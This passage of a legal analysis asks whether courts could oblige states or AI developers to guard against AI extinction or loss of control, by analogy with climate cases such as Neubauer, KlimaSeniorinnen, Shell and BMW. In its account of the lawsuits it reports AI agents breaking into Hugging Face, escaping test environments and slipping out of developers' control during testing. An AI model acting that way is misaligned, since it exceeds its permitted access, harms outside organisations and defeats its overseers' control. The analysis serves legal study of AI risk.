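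But states have not committed to what the scientists propose. The nearest thing in treaty law is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires each party to assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. Until governments agree on a common standard, a court would probably give them much more discretion than it gave Switzerland, and might review only whether they had investigated the danger seriously.

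### What if other countries build it anyway?

A government can object that regulating its own AI developers is pointless because companies elsewhere will build the same systems. The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar objection to cutting emissions in *Neubauer* (paras 199 to 204). Germany produces about 2% of the world's CO2 emissions and cannot stop global warming alone. The court inferred from this that the state must work for international solutions and must cut its own emissions even if no agreement comes about. The state may not excuse itself by pointing to emissions in other states.

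The judges' main reason was that international cooperation depends on trust. Under the Paris Agreement each state chooses its own measures, so each needs some assurance that the others will act too. A state that relies on others must not give them reasons to undermine the common effort. By acting itself, it can also show that climate action is compatible with decent living conditions.

The ICJ reached a similar result for international law in its climate opinion of July 2025. It held that states have a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies. A state may be responsible for its own failure even if many others contributed to the same harm. The underlying rule is older and broader than environmental law. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships off Albania, the ICJ held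 that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

These answers establish that a state cannot avoid its duty simply because other states also contribute to the danger, but not that restraint by one state would do any good. For the climate, one state's restraint does help as a matter of physics, because emissions from every state contribute to climate change "in the same way", as the German court put it.

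The effect of one country's restraint on AI risk depends on how the danger arises. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one country closes its company and nobody takes its place, the chance falls to about 3.9%. In that case, each country's restraint reduces the total risk, much as it does for emissions, and the *Neubauer* answer works.

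Suppose that the danger comes only from the first company to build a certain kind of AI system, and that two companies are racing to build it. The chance of catastrophe is 1% if the careful company in country A wins and 3% if the company in country B wins. If A's company would otherwise win, banning it while B carries on triples the danger for everyone, including A's own citizens. If both countries stop, the danger disappears. A's ban therefore lowers the overall risk only if the chance that B will follow is greater than two in three.

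Governments do not know these numbers, and each has a motive to believe that its own companies are the careful ones, so the example does not justify doing nothing. If A required safety tests that halved its company's risk to 0.5%, and the company kept its lead, everyone would be safer whatever B did. Safety tests, independent evaluation and security against model theft would therefore meet the European "real prospect" standard more easily than a unilateral ban.

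Druzin and colleagues describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would gain from restraint. They say that no side can slow down alone. That is hard to reconcile with a duty that binds every state separately, but the duty to cooperate partly reconciles the two. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal ordered Ireland and Britain to cooperate over a British nuclear fuel plant, because "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about its risks and devise ways of dealing with them. A state with a leading AI company would have to do the same with its rivals. For a state with no such company, cooperation might be most of what the duty requires.

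Trust between states is also harder to build over AI. States can estimate one another's emissions from fuel use and monitor the production of nuclear material. Druzin and colleagues point out that AI is code, that the barriers to producing it are falling, and that its spread is hard to contain. States would need some way to verify a promise not to train a certain kind of model before that promise could create the confidence the German judges relied on.

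The claim against a state is stronger for AI than for the climate in one respect. If a single company's system caused a catastrophe, the state that had allowed its development would have controlled the source of all the harm. It could not argue that it contributed only 2%, as a state might about its share of global emissions.

### What if AI saves more lives than it endangers?

AI may also protect life. In 2021, UNESCO encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life, for instance by limiting disease outbreaks. If a strict licensing law delayed a treatment by two years, patients might die waiting for it, and their right to life counts as well.

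John McGinnis, an American law professor, concludes that there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risk. He regards the benefits as certain and the danger as speculative, and would wait until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, object that precautionary policies rest on exaggerated fears and hold back growth and social progress. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) underlies both arguments. He argues that a strong version of the principle is paralysing because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against risky choices would forbid every choice.

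Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophe. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle allows a "large margin of safety" against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. They add that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which means states should choose the cheapest way to reduce a danger but need not show that the benefits exceed the costs.

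This is a good reply to critics who rely on Sunstein and to McGinnis's advice to wait, because knowledge gained after an irreversible loss of control is of no use. It is a weaker reply to the patients, who also have an interest in staying alive. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by one year would lead to a million deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 8,200. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' estimates might think a delay could easily do that, whereas a sceptic might think the chance of extinction is already smaller than that. AI might also help to prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and then the Anti-Catastrophe Principle would count both for and against delay.

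Human rights courts do not decide cases by adding up expected deaths. The European Court of Human Rights gives special weight to national policymakers on general questions where people in a democracy may reasonably differ, but it can still review the effects on individual rights (paras 449 and 450). It would therefore probably accept a law that let development continue under safeguards, and might accept a temporary ban. A government that did nothing would have a weaker case, because most of the measures in the table would delay the benefits only slightly. Many medical tools would fall below the thresholds, and testing a model for shutdown and containment does not stop anyone from later using it to look for drugs.

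## Who could bring a claim about AI catastrophe, and what have lawsuits relied on so far?

A duty to regulate dangerous AI is of little use in court unless someone is entitled to complain that the state has breached it. Judges decide who can sue before they look at the evidence on AI, and the German and European rules favour different claimants. Nobody seems to have tested either set of rules with a claim about AI catastrophe. The lawsuits that warn of one are American and rely mainly on laws about business practices, public nuisance and consumer deception.

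### A complainant in Karlsruhe

Suppose that Lena, a nurse in Leipzig, complains to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state is failing to protect her life against advanced AI. The fact that extinction would kill everyone else too would not count against her, because in *Neubauer* the court did not ask whether the law affected the complainants more than other people. She also would not have to wait for the harm to happen if nobody could undo it later. But she would still need to give a coherent account of the danger, which the woman who feared the collider could not do.

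Choosing what to challenge would be harder. The first climate complainants challenged the state's inaction as such, but once parliament had passed the Climate Change Act, they had to challenge particular provisions. One of these only authorised ministers to set later emission limits. The judges held that it did not yet affect anyone's claim to protection, because people could challenge the ministers' ordinance when it came. If German law merely empowered an agency to write safety rules for AI, Lena might also have to wait for the rules before suing. She could reply that the judges accepted the wait only because they saw no risk of an irreversible violation in the meantime.

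Lena could plead her right to life and still win on dignity or the right to vote, because the court reviews every fundamental right relevant to the subject of a complaint. Most of the climate complainants relied on the duty to protect but won on freedom.

If Lena wanted to challenge the EU's AI Act directly, she would have to go to the EU's own courts in Luxembourg. They hear an individual's challenge to general legislation only if it affects her in a way that distinguishes her from everyone else. In *Carvalho* (2019), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The EU's General Court dismissed their case on this ground, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2021. Nobody could meet that test by complaining about extinction, because it would affect everyone. Lena could instead sue in a German court and try to persuade the judges to ask the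 Court of Justice whether the AI Act is valid.

### An association in Strasbourg

At the European Court of Human Rights, an individual must show exceptional exposure to the danger and a pressing need for protection. Extinction would threaten everyone equally, but a loss of control would endanger some people more than others. For example, a man on a ventilator at home, in a town where AI systems run the power grid, would be more exposed than his neighbours. But if a battery would keep the ventilator going, the Court could reject his claim as it rejected those of the older Swiss women, who could reduce their own risk from the heat.

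An association is therefore the more likely applicant. A hypothetical one, Off Switch, has 3,000 members in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. It complains that the British government lets companies train dangerous models without independent tests.

1. *Lawful establishment.* Off Switch registered in Britain and is suing Britain, so it passes. Against France it would need some standing there.
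2. *Purpose.* Off Switch's statutes would have to mention human rights. A group whose stated aim was "beneficial AI" might fail, but its founders could draft the statutes with the case in mind.
3. *Qualification and representativeness.* The Court looks at such things as non-profit status, the association's record of activity, its membership and the openness of its governance. Off Switch publishes its accounts and employs engineers who test models. A large donation from a rival AI company would hurt it here.
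4. *A threat to the people it represents.* Although no member need qualify as a victim, Off Switch must show that AI threatens people in Britain in a way the Convention covers, so the weakness of the evidence about how a catastrophe would happen comes back at this point.

Even if Off Switch met all four conditions, the Court would have to agree to apply them outside climate change, which looks unlikely. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the 2025 judgment on toxic waste around Naples, associations applied alongside residents, but the Court turned the associations away because it regarded the new rule as specific to climate change. Off Switch could reply that the Naples residents could sue for themselves, whereas no individual could ever qualify over extinction, so nobody could complain unless associations could. Britain could reply that the rule drew on the Aarhus Convention, which is about the environment.

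Off Switch would also have to go through the British courts first and apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final decision. If the British courts refused to examine its case, it might have a separate complaint about access to a court, as the Swiss association did. That complaint would help only if Britain had AI safety rules that the authorities were not applying.

### Claims against other countries

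Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country is a party to the Convention. *Duarte Agostinho*, decided on the same day as the Swiss case, shows that a cross-border claim can fail even when the countries involved are parties. Six young people in Portugal applied in 2020, three years after wildfires there killed more than 100 people. They argued that 32 other states had power over their lives because those states controlled the emissions that were warming Portugal.

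The Convention obliges a state to protect people within its jurisdiction, which normally means people on its territory. There are exceptions, such as when a state's army controls an area abroad. The judges refused to add one for climate change. Emissions anywhere affect people everywhere, so such an exception could have made each state owe duties to almost anyone in the world, with no foreseeable limit. The complaint against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first tried the Portuguese courts.

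By the same reasoning, a resident of London could complain about Britain's supervision of Google DeepMind, but a resident of Warsaw could not. The Warsaw resident could sue Poland, which decides how far Polish hospitals and power stations depend on AI but has little influence over what companies train in California. Her claim would therefore be more useful against a loss of control, which depends partly on the access that people give AI systems locally, than against a pathogen designed and released on another continent.

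Other bodies have been more open to claims from abroad. The German judges admitted the complaints from Bangladesh and Nepal about the duty to protect, because they could not rule out from the start that German fundamental rights applied. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted in principle that a state can be responsible to children abroad for emissions from its territory, but it dismissed the complaint because the children had not first gone to national courts. Neither route is available against the United States or China, the main AI powers. The United States has never ratified the children's convention, and China has not accepted its procedure for individual complaints. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not let individuals complain to the committee that supervises the covenant.

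### The lawsuits so far

Four American nonprofit groups (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones by themselves.

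The first part resembles the request of the woman who wanted the collider's energy capped at the level older machines had reached. Unlike energy, AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement. A judge who granted the order would have to decide whether a model that is better at chemistry and worse at programming counts as more capable.

The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) sets them out, the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

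- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems work on making better AI systems;
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses humans across the board;
- putting advanced models into use although they could cause a catastrophe;
- putting models into use that break into outsiders' computers;
- putting models into use that may slip out of their developers' control.

Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs also say the companies are creating a public nuisance and acting against California's policy of promoting safe AI. They cite a state law that prevents developers from defending themselves by saying their AI caused the harm autonomously. They also quote a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This warning supports their request for a court order now, since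 nobody could pay compensation afterwards.

A private plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law only if the unfair practice has cost it money or property. According to the Associated Press (*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, ABC News, 2026), the four groups claim that the dangers of AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against an insurer. The groups' right to sue would therefore rest on their own staff costs, although they want the court to prevent human extinction.

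Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for a freeze much harder to make. He points out that evidence of AI's dangers does not establish that a judge can legally suspend a whole field of technology. He also objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines, which nobody can predict with complete certainty, because people can monitor and limit the risks. This is a fair criticism of the step from "black box" to "uncontrollable", but the plaintiffs also describe AI agents that broke out of test environments.

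By 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit over the companies' not stopping, and no defendant had filed a response. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit in which the plaintiffs accuse the same companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google) of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

State governments sued before the nonprofits did. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September the state asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the state's lawyers on the company's "potentially civilization-ending endeavors". The motion was still pending in mid-November.

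Florida used statements by people at OpenAI as evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the state's lawyers quoted Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans could keep them under control. They also quoted Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and says it will resume only with additional safeguards. Florida wants an outsider to approve the decision to resume, but the state law behind the request seems to have no force outside Florida.

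Eight more states, including Iowa, Kansas and Arizona, sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says the suits are mainly about chatbots that encourage delusions or help users plan violence. The states also want a ban on models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

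California followed with a suit against OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This suit may matter more than Florida's because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a Californian court's order would apply where the company works.

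Earlier private suits did not succeed. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in a federal court in California. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, most of the complaint concerned personal data that OpenAI had allegedly taken from the internet, but the plaintiffs also warned of a "catastrophic risk to humanity" and sought a temporary freeze until an independent council could approve uses of the products. They withdrew the suit that September, before any judge had ruled on it. A different law firm filed a closely similar case, which Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed in May 2024. He told the plaintiffs that they were in a court of law, not at a town hall meeting, and allowed them to file a shorter complaint about their legal claims.

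### What each basis offers and lacks

None of these plaintiffs has based a case on human rights. Each law they relied on instead avoids a problem that a rights claim would have, but has problems of its own.

| Basis | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | Nonprofits can seek an order before any disaster, and can rely on breaches of other laws. | A private plaintiff needs a financial loss of its own, and a judge must first find the practice unlawful or unfair. |
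| Public nuisance | It covers harm to a whole community, so a danger to everyone is an advantage. | Courts may weigh the harm against the social value of the activity. Private plaintiffs normally need a special injury. |
| Consumer protection | State attorneys general have clear powers and can seek penalties. | It mainly concerns misleading statements to customers. |
| Human rights, through the state's duty to protect | It protects life itself, whether or not the victim is a customer or has lost money. | It is a claim against the state, and courts usually leave the state to choose the means. |

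Consumer protection law is the worst fit for a claim about extinction. Florida wants OpenAI to stop describing ChatGPT as safe, but a company could comply with such a demand just by warning customers that its product might kill everyone. Developers have given such warnings for years, and candid warnings weaken a claim of deception.

Public nuisance fits better, and a public official who uses it does not need to show a special injury. The Florida Attorney General sues under a power to enforce the law in the public interest. But American courts disagree about how far nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, such as polluted water and blocked roads. California judges applied it to lead paint in homes, while the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid sales. Courts may also weigh harm against social value, which brings back the argument that AI may save more lives than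 it endangers. California has tried to narrow the question by weighing only the value of unsafe testing, not of AI as a whole.

The penalties are small compared with the danger. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could instead count, for example, the number of people OpenAI misled, but only an order to change how the company works would do much about a catastrophe.

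### Why American plaintiffs avoid constitutional rights

American climate plaintiffs have tried constitutional rights, with mixed results. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015, claiming a right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. A federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that some of them had suffered concrete injuries, even if many other people had suffered them too. But it dismissed the case by two votes to one because it thought judges could not order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2025.

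In her dissent, Judge Josephine Staton came closer to addressing extinction than most judges have. She compared the government to one that shuts down the country's only defences while an asteroid approaches, and she argued that the Constitution does not permit the nation's wilful destruction. Her reasoning would suit someone bringing a claim about AI catastrophe well, but it was one judge's view and did not prevail.

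Young people in Montana did win. In December 2024, the state's supreme court held that Montana could not forbid its agencies from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects. The plaintiffs could rely on an express right in the state constitution to "a clean and healthful environment", and no similar right mentions AI. They also asked the judges only to strike down a law, a much simpler remedy than a national plan.

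An AI claimant would face a further difficulty in the United States because the federal Constitution mostly forbids the government to harm people and does not require it to protect them from one another, as the Supreme Court held in 1989 after a county failed to save a boy from his violent father. The duty to protect, on which the European argument depends, therefore has no real federal counterpart. Suing a company does not avoid the worry about the role of judges either. When a Hawaii resident sued in federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate its safety measures, the company answered that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president, as he recounts in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. A claimant using state nuisance or unfair competition law would at least be asking judges to do something they have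 long done, which is to stop businesses from endangering the public.

### Nothing comparable in Europe

As of mid-November 2026, no one appears to have brought a human rights complaint about AI extinction or loss of control before a European court. Europeans have won rights cases about algorithms already in use. In 2020, in a case brought by civil society groups, a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch government system that searched personal data for likely benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. The groups could point to a system that the state itself ran and to neighbourhoods where it had been used. European action on the risks of the most advanced models has come from regulators rather than courts. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies.

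The time a case takes may also deter claimants. The Swiss women wrote to their government in November 2016 and won in April 2024. At that pace, an association that wrote to its government in January 2027 would get a judgment in mid-2034. The European Court can order a state to act while a case is pending if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, but it rarely does so outside cases such as deportation. In August 2008 it refused opponents' request for an order to stop CERN's collider from starting.

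## Have courts applied the climate reasoning to companies?

If the hypothetical association Off Switch won in Strasbourg, Britain would have to regulate Google DeepMind, but the company would have no new obligations until Parliament or a regulator acted. Both climate judgments also bind only states, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. To reach companies directly, climate campaigners sued large emitters in civil courts, where they had to find a way to make rights that bind only the state count against a business.

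Courts have considered two versions of the climate reasoning in suits against companies. The Dutch suit against Shell concerned the danger from warming itself, like the Swiss women's complaint. The German suits against BMW and Mercedes-Benz concerned the restrictions that warming will later force on people, as in *Neubauer*. The Dutch version has done better, although neither has left a company with a binding limit on its emissions.

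### A duty without a percentage

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell in 2019 with six other organisations and more than 17,000 citizens. Under Dutch law, a company that breaks no statute can still act unlawfully by falling short of an unwritten standard of care. TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice* reports that the campaigners argued this standard reflects the rights to life and family life in the European Convention. On this view, the Convention helps a judge decide how careful Shell must be, even though it does not bind Shell.

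In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The order included Scope 3 emissions, which for Shell come mostly from customers burning its fuel.

The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order against Shell in November 2024 but held that the company still has its own responsibility to reduce emissions. As Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff explain in *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the court reasoned that human rights provisions can help to define this responsibility, which does not depend on what governments or competitors do (paras 7.24 to 7.27). The court also found that EU climate law leaves room for it, because the legislators did not mean to regulate companies' obligations exhaustively (para. 7.53).

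The appeal judges could not set a specific emissions cut under the duty. They found no scientific agreement on how far the oil and gas sector should cut its Scope 3 emissions (para. 7.82). A global average does not determine how much one supplier should cut. For example, if a company sells gas to a power station that used to burn coal, its own Scope 3 emissions rise while global emissions fall. According to Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026), the judges also accepted that other suppliers might meet the demand if Shell sold less.

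Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, replies in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* that all the science in the case points towards cuts, and that the judges should have treated the differing figures as a range and chosen from it. Dutch judges did that in *Urgenda* when they ordered the state to reach the bottom of an IPCC range of emission cuts. But that range applied to developed countries as a group and governments had repeatedly endorsed it, whereas nobody had agreed on a range for a single oil company. The form of the claim also mattered, because an uncertain budget was enough in *Neubauer*, where the judges only ordered parliament to plan, but Milieudefensie had asked for a percentage.

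Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and the pleading notes in Milieudefensie (2026) show that Shell cross-appealed. The Supreme Court heard both sides on 22 May 2026. It takes no new evidence and checks only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately. Insurance Journal (2026) expected a decision in early 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected one between April and September.

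In April 2026 Milieudefensie started a second suit, asking the court to bar Shell from bringing new oil and gas fields into production. Shell has stakes in 700 undeveloped fields, according to taz's *Klimaklage in den Niederlanden*. The appeal judges had said that investing in new fields might conflict with Shell's duty, so Milieudefensie now seeks a ban on particular projects as well as gradual cuts from 2030 to 2050. Shell answers that other producers would develop the same resources.

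A French court seems to have been less receptive to that answer. On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Milieudefensie says in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak* that the judges also rejected the company's argument that an obligation would have no effect.

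### How a constitutional right reaches a car manufacturer

Fundamental rights in the German Basic Law also bind the state and not companies. They reach private disputes indirectly, in four steps:

1. Courts are part of the state, so judges must respect fundamental rights when they interpret the Civil Code. The Federal Constitutional Court established this in the *Lüth* case of 1958. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had made antisemitic propaganda under the Nazis. A civil court ordered Lüth to stop, and the Constitutional Court overturned the order because it ignored his freedom of expression.
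2. The Civil Code must contain a right that corresponds to the constitutional one. Section 823 protects life, health, property and certain "other" rights against everybody. Since the 1950s judges have counted among these a general right of personality, which derives from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development.
3. The violation must have happened or be about to happen. Judges apply section 1004 by analogy, so that people can go to court over a threat.
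4. The defendant must be responsible. If the harm would come through someone else's action, the defendant must have contributed to it and breached a reasonable duty of its own.

Three directors of Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH), an environmental group, sued BMW and Mercedes-Benz in 2021 as private individuals, relying on their rights of personality. They wanted the companies to stop selling cars with combustion engines after October 2030 unless the cars ran on climate-neutral fuel. They argued that each car sold before then uses up part of the carbon budget and brings forward the date when parliament must abruptly restrict travel, heating and even communication.

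They also calculated a budget for BMW, which the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) recorded in *Unbegründeter Unterlassungsanspruch wegen des Inverkehrbringens von Kraftfahrzeugen mit Verbrennungsmotoren* (2023). Cars produce 7.42% of global emissions, so from 2022 onwards the world's cars could emit another 37.9 gigatonnes of CO2. BMW had 2.88% of the car market, which gave it 1,092 million tonnes. BMWs already on the road would emit 488 million tonnes of that, leaving 604 million for new ones. A judge who adopted this budget would have had to explain why a company's allowance should depend on its sales, much as the Constitutional Court had to defend dividing the world's budget by population.

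The claimants lost at every level. Courts in Stuttgart dismissed the Mercedes-Benz case in September 2022 and November 2023, and courts in Munich dismissed the BMW case in February and October 2023, according to Climate Case Chart, a litigation database. The Munich appeal judges thought the right of personality did not cover such a threat. They added that BMW's 0.2% of global emissions was only an isolated contribution.

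On 23 March 2026 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, dismissed the final appeals in both cases. In its BMW judgment, *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (2026), the court was more sympathetic to the claimants on the second step than the Munich judges had been. It thought the right of personality probably covered the restrictions the claimants feared (paras 15 to 21), but left the question open because the argument failed at a later step.

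The claim against BMW failed at the third step because BMW's sales did not threaten anyone's freedom in the sense of *Neubauer*. As in the complaints against the federal states, there was no emissions budget. No law sets one for a single company, so BMW's sales do not make later restrictions legally inevitable (paras 28 and 29). The judges therefore did not decide whether the advance effect could apply between private parties. *KlimaSeniorinnen* did not help the claimants either. The judges noted that Strasbourg's test for individuals is much stricter than the German one, and nothing showed that the three directors were in a special position (para. 30).

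The argument would also have failed at the fourth step, because parliament would impose the restrictions and BMW has no vote there. BMW had not breached any duty either. The Federal Court accepted that anyone who creates a danger must take reasonable precautions, and that obeying public law does not always discharge this duty (para. 41). But EU rules already limit the average emissions of a manufacturer's new cars and currently ban new combustion cars from 2035. The legislators wrote these rules with the Paris targets in mind, and an earlier date set by judges would have undermined the legislators' decision (para. 43).

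De Jong and Reiff object in Verfassungsblog that no statute contained Germany's national carbon budget either, so the Federal Court could at least have examined the figure for BMW. Geiger made a similar objection about the federal states. The objection seems right, although the claimants against BMW would still have lost on the question of responsibility. De Jong and Reiff also question the view that only parliament can divide up the burden of cutting emissions. The Cantonal Court of Zug, in Switzerland, took a different approach in a suit against the cement company Holcim, holding that a claim remains a matter of private law even if it has political consequences.

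The defeat is narrow because the directors never claimed that BMW's emissions would damage their health or property. A Greenpeace-backed suit against Volkswagen does rely on such direct effects, and it was before an appeal court in May 2026. DUH said it would study the ruling before deciding whether to go to the Federal Constitutional Court, according to electrive's *DUH fails in climate lawsuit against BMW and Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

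### What would let a court bind an AI developer

Suppose Lena, the nurse in Leipzig, sued an AI developer because the state might one day have to close data centres and ration hospital care. She would fail, as the DUH directors did, because no budget binds the developer and parliament would order the closures. She would have a stronger claim if she argued that the developer's system could kill her. Section 823 lists life among the rights it protects, so she would hardly need the constitution, and the company would cause the harm without any act of parliament.

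A claim about loss of control would be harder, but the right of personality might support it. The Federal Court noted that this right is especially open to development because it must address new dangers from scientific and technical progress. The court also said that the right does not protect people against everything that might impair their self-determination (para. 17).

Lena would then need something a judge could measure the developer's conduct against. Based on the climate suits, this could be a limit set by legislation, a calculable share of responsibility or a specific dangerous act.

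Emissions law sets limits far more effectively than AI law, since the EU's computing threshold does not stop anyone from training a model. Judges can also enforce limits through permits. On 13 November 2026 the Norwegian Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields. Green (2026) analyses what the ruling demands of environmental assessments in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*. A court hearing an AI case would have no such approval to annul.

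Looser regulation has one advantage for a claimant. BMW could point to a rule that set an end date for the sales in dispute. The AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks is open-ended, so a judge could require a further safety test without contradicting the legislature. The Federal Court also limited BMW's defence to situations where the facts of the individual case are not decisive (para. 42). A case about a model that has escaped its test environment would depend more on its own facts than a case about petrol cars, which are much alike.

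Responsibility is also easier to divide for emissions than for AI risk, at least before any harm occurs. BMW's 0.2% share can be calculated, but nobody can say what share of the risk of extinction comes from a particular AI developer. However, an AI claimant might not need to prove a share if a single system could cause the whole harm. The developer's better defence would be like Shell's, that a rival would build the same system. As with governments, that defence is weaker against a required safety test than against a ban.

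The clearest advantage of AI cases over climate cases is that they can target specific dangerous acts. Selling one car endangers nobody in particular, and Milieudefensie had to challenge new oilfields to find decisions that a judge could simply forbid. AI developers routinely make decisions of that kind, such as starting a training run, connecting an agent to the internet or publishing a model's weights. The duty to take precautions applies to every kind of danger, including some that arise only when a third party misuses what the defendant created.

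If a user designed a pathogen with an AI model, the developer would be responsible only if it could have prevented the misuse and had breached a reasonable duty (paras 34 and 35). A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse the request or cut off the user. A company that has published the weights can do neither, so a court would have to ask whether publishing them was careful enough.

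The claimant would also have to ask for something precise. The DUH directors asked, as an alternative request, that BMW do nothing incompatible with climate neutrality from 2045. The Federal Court found this too vague, partly because BMW could not be sure of complying even if it stopped selling combustion cars at once (para. 55). An order to keep AI under human control would also be too vague, and so might the ban on more capable systems that the American nonprofits want. An order barring a named model from internet access until independent engineers have shown they can shut it down would be much easier to enforce.

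A claimant suing a company would have to prove a concrete threat, which Lliuya failed to do against RWE. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, could probably identify the act, the company responsible and the damage. But someone who sued a company over the risk of extinction would face the same gap in the evidence as in a claim against the state.

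## Could EU due diligence law count extinction or loss of control as an adverse impact?

Lena, the nurse in Leipzig, had no standard against which a civil judge could measure an AI developer's conduct. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) sets one for the largest companies. They must look for harm to human rights in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and suppliers, and try to prevent it. The directive has no rule on AI, so it covers extinction or loss of control only if they fit its general definition of an adverse human rights impact.

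EU lawmakers adopted the CSDDD in 2024 and cut it back before it applied to anyone. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) raised the company size thresholds and removed an EU-wide liability rule and a duty concerning climate change. Member states must write the remaining rules into national law by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. Until then nobody can use the directive against a company, although France has had a similar law since 2017.

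### The definition and the list of rights

Article 3 of the European Union's amended *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines an adverse human rights impact as "an impact on persons resulting from" an abuse of a human right. The Annex lists 16 rights and prohibitions, each tied to an international treaty. Many concern work, such as the bans on child labour and forced labour, but it also includes the rights to life, liberty and privacy.

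A right that is missing from the list can still count if it appears in one of the treaties that the Annex names. These are the two main UN covenants, the children's convention and eight labour conventions. Three conditions then apply:

- a company or other legal entity can abuse the right;
- the abuse directly impairs an interest that the treaties protect;
- the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk that the right may be affected.

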